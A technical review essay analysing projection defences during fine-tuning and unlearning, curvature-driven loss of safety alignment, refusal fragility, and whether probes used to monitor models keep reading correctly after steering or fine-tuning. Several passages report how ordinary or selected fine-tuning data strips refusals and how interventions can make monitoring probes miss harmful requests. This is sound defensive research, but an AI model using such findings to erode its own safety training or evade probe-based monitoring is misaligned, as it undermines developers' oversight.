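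This bound shows why it helps to recompute the projection at each step. If unlearning covers a total distance D in T equal steps, each step has length D/T and the bounds add up to KD²/(2T), so taking ten times as many steps cuts the total to a tenth. A single projection computed at the start allows a rise of ½KD², however small the steps are. However, the projection protects only the retained examples in the batch and others with similar gradients.

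Zhou and colleagues added the projection to eight unlearning methods, and it usually helped. When a three-billion-weight Llama was trained to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors with SimNPO, the projection improved both forgetting and retention. Extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can complete facts, fell from 0.247 to 0.109 on deleted facts and rose from 0.607 to 0.798 on retained ones. With NPO on the same task, though, the projection lowered utility from 0.483 to 0.433.

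Sometimes projection preserves the model by preventing most of the unlearning. Without projection, one unlearning method reduced a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions in WMDP from 44.5 to 24.6 per cent, but its general knowledge score on MMLU fell from 58.5 to 25.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. With projection, MMLU was 55.0 per cent, but accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only to 38.2 per cent. For plain gradient-based unlearning, projection improved both scores slightly.

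### When training curves towards protected directions

Springer and colleagues argue that projection gives only temporary protection to safety, because training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. They call the circumstances in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safety at the starting weights θ*, let P project onto its d most sensitive directions, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The condition has three parts:

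- Low-rank sensitivity: the top d eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step barely enters the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the gradient soon turns towards it.

The term Hg is the acceleration of the training path. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After time t,

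θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Fine-tuning can damage protected behaviour even when its first step does not. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is y + cxy and the protected loss is ½λx², where c and λ are positive constants. The fine-tuning gradient is (cy, 1 + cx), which is (0, 1) at the start, so the first step changes only y and leaves the protected loss unchanged. But once y is negative, the gradient's x component is also negative, so gradient descent increases x. To leading order in the training time t, y = −t and x = ½ct², so the protected loss rises to λc²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

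Springer and colleagues derive the same growth in the general case. The movement into the sensitive subspace, weighted by sensitivity, is at least about ½γt², so half its square is at least about γ²t⁴/8. They conclude that alignment loss is "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions.

That conclusion is too strong. The full lower bound on the movement is

½γt² − √λₘₐₓ εt − Ct³

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of F and C is a constant. At very short times the initial overlap, in the second term, can outweigh the curvature, and at long times the last term can. The bound says something only between these times, and if γ is too small, there is no such interval.

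The proof also has a gap. The formula for damage is an approximation, and the proof bounds its error only by a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. The proof subtracts this error but then leaves it out of the result.

The gap matters because all three conditions can hold without fourth-power damage. For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the protected loss becomes ½λ(x − ½cy²)². Its gradient and curvature at the starting point are unchanged, so the three conditions still hold with the same γ. But the protected loss is now zero along the curve x = ½cy², and the training path bends with that curve. The leading terms of the damage cancel, and the remaining damage grows with the eighth power of time. An appendix to the paper covers sensitive directions that rotate, but it also requires the coupling to exceed a rotation term, and this example does not meet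 that condition.

The theorem also describes training *without* projection. In the first version of the example, removing the x component from every update keeps x at exactly zero, so the protected loss never rises. More generally, if every applied update is orthogonal to a fixed subspace, so is their sum, however much the loss curves. Coupling can therefore damage protected behaviour if a developer checks the overlap once and then trains without projection, but not if they project every step.

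A fixed projection fails when the protected valley bends. With the second protected loss, holding x at zero while y moves to −t does λc²t⁴/8 of damage, which unprojected training would have avoided. A developer could follow the valley by re-estimating the sensitive direction during training, and Springer and colleagues recommend methods that track it.

Their experiments don't measure the coupling γ or whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. They consider that the second-order calculation requires too much computation for now. They cite other researchers' reports of sudden safety failures as support, but slower growth can also look sudden when each answer counts only as a refusal or a failure. A direct test would track the log-probability of refusals during fine-tuning. When the training time doubles, damage from curvature coupling should grow about sixteenfold, and damage from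 ordinary overlap about fourfold.

### Overlap that is there from the start

Real updates can damage protected behaviour without curvature coupling if they overlap with the sensitive directions from the beginning. In the earlier example of a billion-weight model, an update with 1 per cent of its squared length in the sensitive subspace does 100,000 times as much damage as a random update of the same length, even if training follows a straight line.

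Measured overlaps can be larger still. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. They compared the direction that most reduces the Alpaca loss with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely. The cosine between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. A layer of the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 has about 200 million weights, so the null model predicts a typical cosine of 0.00007.

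A likely reason is that Alpaca teaches a model to do what the user asks, and harmful answers also comply with the user's request. The measurement compares gradients, not finished updates, and a single harmful direction is not the same as the sensitive subspace of the Fisher matrix. Still, the result suggests that initial orthogonality, the second part of Springer and colleagues' condition, may often fail for ordinary instruction data.

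Springer and colleagues' overlap scores are consistent with this. When they trained all the weights, the scores were high for bad advice and lower for ordinary data. The table shows the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests, rated from 1 (harmless) to 5, after training all the weights or only low-rank updates (LoRA).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
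|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to resemble harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
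| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all of Llama's weights were trained, the low-overlap datasets did much less harm, as the score predicts, but the chosen Alpaca examples raised the harm rating to 3.70 although their overlap score did not stand out. In Qwen, the maths problems did nearly as much harm as the medical advice despite their low overlap. Low overlap is therefore not a reliable sign that a dataset is safe.

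With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harm clearly, although harm still varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89 in Llama. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations that they did not test. LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix computed before training no longer describes the model. Damage under LoRA may also depend more on curvature coupling.

### Is there a separate safety subspace to protect?

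Projection can preserve safety without impairing learning much only if the two depend on different directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests this in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. Its candidate safety subspace consists of the strongest directions in the difference between each aligned model's weights and those of its base model. It then fine-tunes the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful answers.

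One result agrees with the null model. The share of an update's squared length inside the candidate subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces. This was true of both the maths updates and the harmful ones, so the size of the overlap did not distinguish between them.

But the effects on behaviour differed from what the null model predicts. When the experimenters kept only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace, it had larger effects, both good and bad, than an equally large random part. In Qwen2.5-3B, full fine-tuning on the mixture raised maths accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and the harm rating from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping half of the directions, chosen for their importance in alignment, gave 65 per cent accuracy and a harm rating of 1.69, compared with 64 per cent and 1.57 for a random half.

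Removing the alignment directions from an update did not separate safety from learning either. Maths accuracy fell faster than when the experimenters removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The strongest directions of the different updates also overlapped more than they would by chance. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the maths and the harmful updates.

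This is strong evidence that developers cannot find a safety subspace by subtracting one model from another. It is weaker evidence about the Fisher matrix's sensitive directions, which the study did not test. Projection may still protect safety, but the study shows that this protection is likely to sacrifice some of the new skill.

### How fine-tuning changes the curvature

A Fisher matrix measured before training may soon be out of date. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each block of weights before and after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. For one block of weights in the last layer, the eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold, while the one for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, the eigenvalue for refusals fell.

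They take this to mean that fine-tuning makes the refusal mechanism more fragile, but the curvature could also have sharpened because the model had already become less likely to refuse. They computed the matrix from gradients on fixed refusal answers, and these gradients grow as the model's probability of refusing falls. In a choice between two tokens, the gradient of the refusal token's log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square, which enters the matrix, rises 2,500-fold. Measuring the curvature after each training step would show whether it rises before refusals start to fail.

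Guo and colleagues also traced the loss of refusal to the last layer. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the aligned model's restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusal at the first token. But only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so the replacement would almost certainly have worked wherever in the network the damage began.

The behavioural results are clearer. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised attack success from 6 to about 76 per cent. Using the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to a harmful gradient raised it to 53 per cent. For a version of the model with extra safety training, attack success after fine-tuning was 83 per cent with random examples and 54 per cent with the selected ones. A second way of choosing low-conflict examples helped less, and in one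 of three cases did worse than random selection.

So reducing the initial overlap prevents some of the damage but leaves most of it. Springer and colleagues' theory would predict this, but the explanation may be simpler. The selection method compares gradients with those of a single harmful dataset, so the chosen examples may still overlap with other directions that refusal depends on.

LoRA limited the damage at first, with attack success at only 2.4 per cent after 100 Alpaca examples, but this rose to 44.8 per cent after 5,000. Fine-tuning on 10 safety examples then restored full refusal in the model trained on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough for the model trained on 5,000. Any projection defence should be compared with this kind of repair, since it needs so little data.

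### How well projection defends safety

Some defences project updates onto an alignment direction instead of removing the component along it. Yang and colleagues give a reason for this. They defined the alignment direction as the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights of Llama-2-7B, and found that harmful updates had an average cosine of only 0.0006 with it. These updates quickly made the model unsafe, but it stayed safe after much longer steps along the alignment direction. Removing a harmful update's component along that direction would reduce the update's squared length by only about 0.00004 per cent, so it would give almost no protection.

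Safe LoRA, an existing defence, projects the weight changes onto a subspace derived from the alignment difference after training. Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, penalises the component orthogonal to the alignment direction during training and does not penalise the component along it. They compared the two methods by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, of which 0 to 20 per cent were harmful.

On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 21.5 per cent of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8 per cent with Safe LoRA and 4.1 per cent with AsFT. With 20 per cent harmful data, the rates were 46.8, 20.0 and 6.0 per cent. Safe LoRA lowered average accuracy on the task from 83.3 to 81.0 per cent, while AsFT raised it slightly, to 83.8. Both methods therefore made the models much safer with little or no loss of accuracy. But these gains apply mainly to poisoned data, because even ordinary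 fine-tuning led to unsafe answers only 2.4 per cent of the time when the data had no harmful examples.

It is less clear that AsFT succeeds because of the alignment direction. If AsFT treats the weight difference as a single direction, as the cosine measurement does, any harmful update lies almost entirely outside that direction. Penalising the part outside it is then nearly the same as penalising the update's total length, so AsFT may work by keeping the model close to its original weights. Penalising length alone would be a simple way to test this.

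Safety gradients can also be used without projection. Wu and colleagues perturb the model's activations during fine-tuning, using a contrast between safe and harmful answers to steer training away from harmful directions. Averaged over three models, the harmful score was 32.5 per cent before fine-tuning, 37.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1 per cent after fine-tuning with their method. Their method therefore improved on the starting level, whereas only keeping updates orthogonal to safety gradients can at best preserve it.

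## Do probes still read correctly when other directions are changed?

Developers can use probes to check whether steering, unlearning or fine-tuning has disturbed something else in the model. But a probe keeps the coefficients it learned from the original model's activations, so the intervention may also distort the probe's readings. According to the randomness argument, any such distortion should be small.

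Researchers who call two probes independent may mean that the probes' directions have a cosine similarity near zero, that their readings are uncorrelated on ordinary text, or that changing the property one probe measures doesn't change the other probe's reading or the behaviour related to it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Orthogonal probes with correlated readings

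Suppose activations have only two coordinates, which average zero, vary independently and have variances of 9 and 1. One probe adds the coordinates, and another subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Their coefficient vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are exactly orthogonal, but both readings mostly follow the first coordinate because it varies more. For probes w₁ and w₂ and activations with covariance Σ, the correlation between the readings is

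w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

In this example it is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

Adding a steering vector v shifts the reading of w₂ by w₂·v. If v points along w₁, the cosine between the probes determines the shift. But the usual steering vector, a difference of averages, need not point the same way as a probe trained on the same data. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a common way to compute a probe, takes the difference v between two class averages and sets w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is now the covariance within the classes. Adding v₁, the difference that belongs to w₁, then shifts the reading of w₂ by

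w₂·v₁ = w₂ᵀΣw₁

This is the within-class covariance of the two readings. If the variances in the example are within-class variances, v₁ is (9, 1). Adding it raises the reading of w₁ by 10 and that of w₂ by 8, although the probes are orthogonal. For probes and steering vectors of this kind, the correlation between readings, not the cosine between the probes, predicts the side effect.

Whitening makes the two measures agree. It multiplies centred activations by Σ^(−½), which gives them a variance of 1 in every direction, and multiplies the probes by Σ^½ to keep their readings the same. In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate of each activation by 3 and turns the probes into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8.

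### Whitened concepts and made-up ones

A dispute over whitening shows how easily researchers can mistake near-orthogonality for something a model has learned. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the last step of Gemma-2B, which scores each possible next token by the inner product of the model's final activation and that token's vector. They whitened the roughly 256,000 token vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions each. Then they used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to estimate vectors for 593 noun concepts such as "animal" and "mammal".

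They reasoned that making animal words more likely should not change the balance between mammals and birds. The animal vector should therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, and to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. The cosines they measured were close to zero.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears in cases where it should have no meaning. Using the original code, they found it for joy and sadness, which are opposites, and for random lists of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". They also found it when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. The result for opposites is the least convincing, because a context that makes "joy" a likely next word may make "sadness" likely too.

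Their explanation is that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Whitening makes all the covariance eigenvalues equal, so the participation ratio equals the number of coordinates, 2,048. The typical cosine between two randomly chosen tokens is then 1/√2,048, or 0.022, whatever the model has learned. Whitening therefore guarantees that the null model holds for the average pair of tokens.

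Nested word lists add a further effect. In the simplest case, which Golechha and colleagues analyse, there are no more tokens than coordinates, and whitening can make the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Scale them to length one and let each concept's vector be the average of its word vectors. If a parent concept has N words, its squared length is 1/N. A child concept made from some of the same words has an inner product of 1/N with the parent, so

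(child − parent)·parent = 1/N − 1/N = 0

Any list nested inside another passes the test, even if the words have nothing in common.

Park and colleagues answered their critics with better controls in a revised version of their study. In one, they replaced each concept's parent with a random concept and found cosines far from zero. This is weak evidence against the critics, because subtracting an unrelated vector p from another vector gives the result a component along −p. If the two vectors are nearly orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the result and p is about −0.7.

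In a more informative control, Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the token vectors to words while keeping the lists nested. The orthogonality survived, as the calculation predicts. They then estimated each concept from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so some of the child's words no longer counted towards the parent. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. In the simplest case above, a child with half of its parent's words would have a cosine of −0.24, so the shuffled vectors behave much as unrelated vectors should.

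The model's concept vectors therefore have structure that chance and nesting cannot explain, and they overlap more than they would by chance. Animal words share a component that carries over to words left out of the estimate. Concepts with a common parent, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors, whereas in the shuffled data their vectors were nearly orthogonal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchy to word co-occurrence. It adds a stricter control, which shuffles the vectors only within each small tree of 15 concepts.

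Park and colleagues also added a vector of length one that points from plant to animal. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. The second average is near zero because the changes for individual pairs of words cancel. Those changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. Adding a random vector of length one would produce a similar spread, because whitened token vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and the difference between two independent ones has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

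The whitening method applies only to the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, whereas many probes read earlier ones.

### Overlap that ordinary text seldom uses

Two overlapping features interfere only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure they call effective interference. For two sparse autoencoder features it is

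I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

Suppose features for legal language and baking have a cosine of 0.3 but are active together on 0.1 per cent of tokens, with a joint magnitude M of 4. Their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0012. Features for Python code and indentation have a cosine of 0.02 but are active together on 20 per cent of tokens, with a joint magnitude of 10. Their effective interference is 0.02 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.04, about 33 times as large despite the smaller cosine.

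This average can hide the cases that matter most to someone monitoring a model. On the rare tokens where legal language and baking are both active, they contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while the other pair contributes 0.2 when active together. Costa and Tolooshams suggest reporting the three factors separately, which would show this difference.

Steering can also change how often features are active together. If the legal feature is active on 5 per cent of tokens and a developer steers the model towards baking on every token, both features are active on 5 per cent of tokens. If their joint magnitude stays the same, their effective interference rises from 0.0012 to 0.06, above that of the Python pair. Low interference on ordinary text therefore does not guarantee low interference in a steered model.

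Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M. During training the overall overlap between features increased, while effective interference fell from its peak. The autoencoders mainly separated features that were active together and left others overlapping.

In autoencoders that use separate directions to detect a feature and to write it back, interactions between features made up 40 to 50 per cent of the squared length of the rebuilt activations. Positive interactions exceeded negative ones by 15 to 25 per cent of that squared length. Random directions would give a difference near zero, so features that are active together tend to point partly the same way. In the most constrained autoencoders, the positive and negative interactions largely cancelled, so the result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Costa and Tolooshams define the measure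 for features rather than probes and warn that it does not establish any effect on behaviour.

The cosine between two concepts' representations can predict whether a language model succeeds at a task that needs both concepts. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reliably combined concepts whose representations were nearly orthogonal and tended to fail when the representations were close. The tasks included two-step questions and recall of facts in several languages. Lu and colleagues first had to subtract the average activation of each cluster of prompts, because the raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt.

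### Concepts that separate but do not move separately

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts that can be read separately can also be changed separately. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area (for example, a positive sentence about science in the passive voice). Then they trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

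Each probe was accurate on its own concept and near chance on the others. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues steered the model with autoencoder features, not with the probe directions. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They measured the effect with probes on the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the total change in all values of the other concepts, ignoring signs.

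The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. At 0.25, the total change in the other concepts is four times the intended change. The score somewhat overcounts side effects, because it counts a shift from present to past tense once for each tense. In most setups the best features scored well below 1, and the highest score was 1.29.

The side effects did not come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues steered with two features separately and together, and the sum of the separate changes explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variation in the combined effect. So the effects of two features can add up even when each feature affects several concepts. A possible reason, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier research, is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

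These results come from simple generated sentences and four concepts, and the steering was far stronger than anything in the training data. The experiments also used the final-layer probes as a stand-in for behaviour. If steering towards the past tense changes the sentiment reading, the model may really have become more positive, or the probe may have misread an unusual activation. Scoring the sentiment of the text that the steered model writes would help distinguish these explanations.

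Probes could plausibly misread because they can rely on features that merely accompany their target. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this in an image classifier. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without horses that the probe misclassified as horses, and used these as the positive examples for another probe. Across 148 concepts, the probes trained without images of their target were 74 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes.

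The average cosine between the two kinds of probe was 0.62. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy because both kinds used the same negative examples. Sharing those examples would alone give a cosine of about 0.5 between differences of averages, even if the data were otherwise unrelated. But if a horse probe partly reads grass or fences, an intervention that changes how the network represents grass will also change the probe's reading for horses.

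### Wrong thresholds and lost information

The way to fix a probe that fails after an intervention depends on the kind of failure. If a developer adds the same vector v to every activation at the layer a linear probe w reads, every reading shifts by w·v, which can push many of them across the threshold. The order of the readings stays the same, and moving the threshold by w·v restores the original accuracy exactly.

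Normalisation before the probe also changes the scale of its readings. Suppose a probe's readings average 10 on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 7. If the readings follow bell curves, the probe misses 2.3 per cent of harmful requests. Now suppose an orthogonal steering vector shrinks every reading to 0.8 of its size, as in the earlier normalisation example. The averages become 8 and 3.2 and the standard deviation becomes 1.2, so the probe misses 20 per cent of harmful requests at the old threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5.6 brings the miss rate back to 2.3 per cent.

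Unlearning, fine-tuning and steering at an earlier layer can shift a probe's readings by different amounts for different inputs, changing their order. A new threshold can't fully correct this, so a useful test would measure the old probe on the changed model at both its old threshold and a new one, then compare it with a probe trained from scratch on that model. If only the new probe works, the information is still there but lies along other directions. If the new probe also fails, the information is probably no longer available to a linear probe at that layer.

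### Are features placed like random vectors?

The randomness argument for probes usually assumes superposition, with features pointing in more or less arbitrary directions. A feature in a random direction relative to a layer's neurons would spread over about a third of them, as measured by the participation ratio of its squared coordinates. Each neuron would then carry a small part of almost every feature.

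*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, autumn 2026) suggests that neurons are much tidier than that. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, while another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job. The essay argues that networks group related things together, and that smaller networks use broader categories rather than combining unrelated ones.

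Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve unrelated contexts at different times. For example, one in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The researchers also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to predict how a change at one layer affects a probe at a later one.

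Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. This is some evidence that probes trained before fine-tuning will keep working afterwards, but it is indirect because a fine-tuned model can use the same neurons in new combinations. Neurons chosen as detectors usually recognised harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

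Other researchers doubt how far these findings go. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

The number of neurons a model uses at once also matters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected parts raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per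 cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron has a clear function, many more of them contribute at once in a larger model, and their overlaps can add up.

Tidy neurons still overlap in the residual stream, where most probes read. Each neuron writes along a fixed direction, and a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 residual coordinates. Because the participation ratio of these directions can't exceed 4,096, the root-mean-square cosine between different neurons' directions is at least 0.013. Random directions would give 0.016, so training can't reduce the average overlap much below the random level.

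Training can still determine which neurons or features overlap. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features that occur together lie much closer to each other than they would if their positions were random. Mathematics and code features, for example, form a cluster. The features as a whole are also anisotropic, most strongly in the middle layers. A probe for malicious code is therefore likely to overlap more with a steering vector for ordinary code than the null model predicts, while its overlap with a steering vector for baking may be close to chance.
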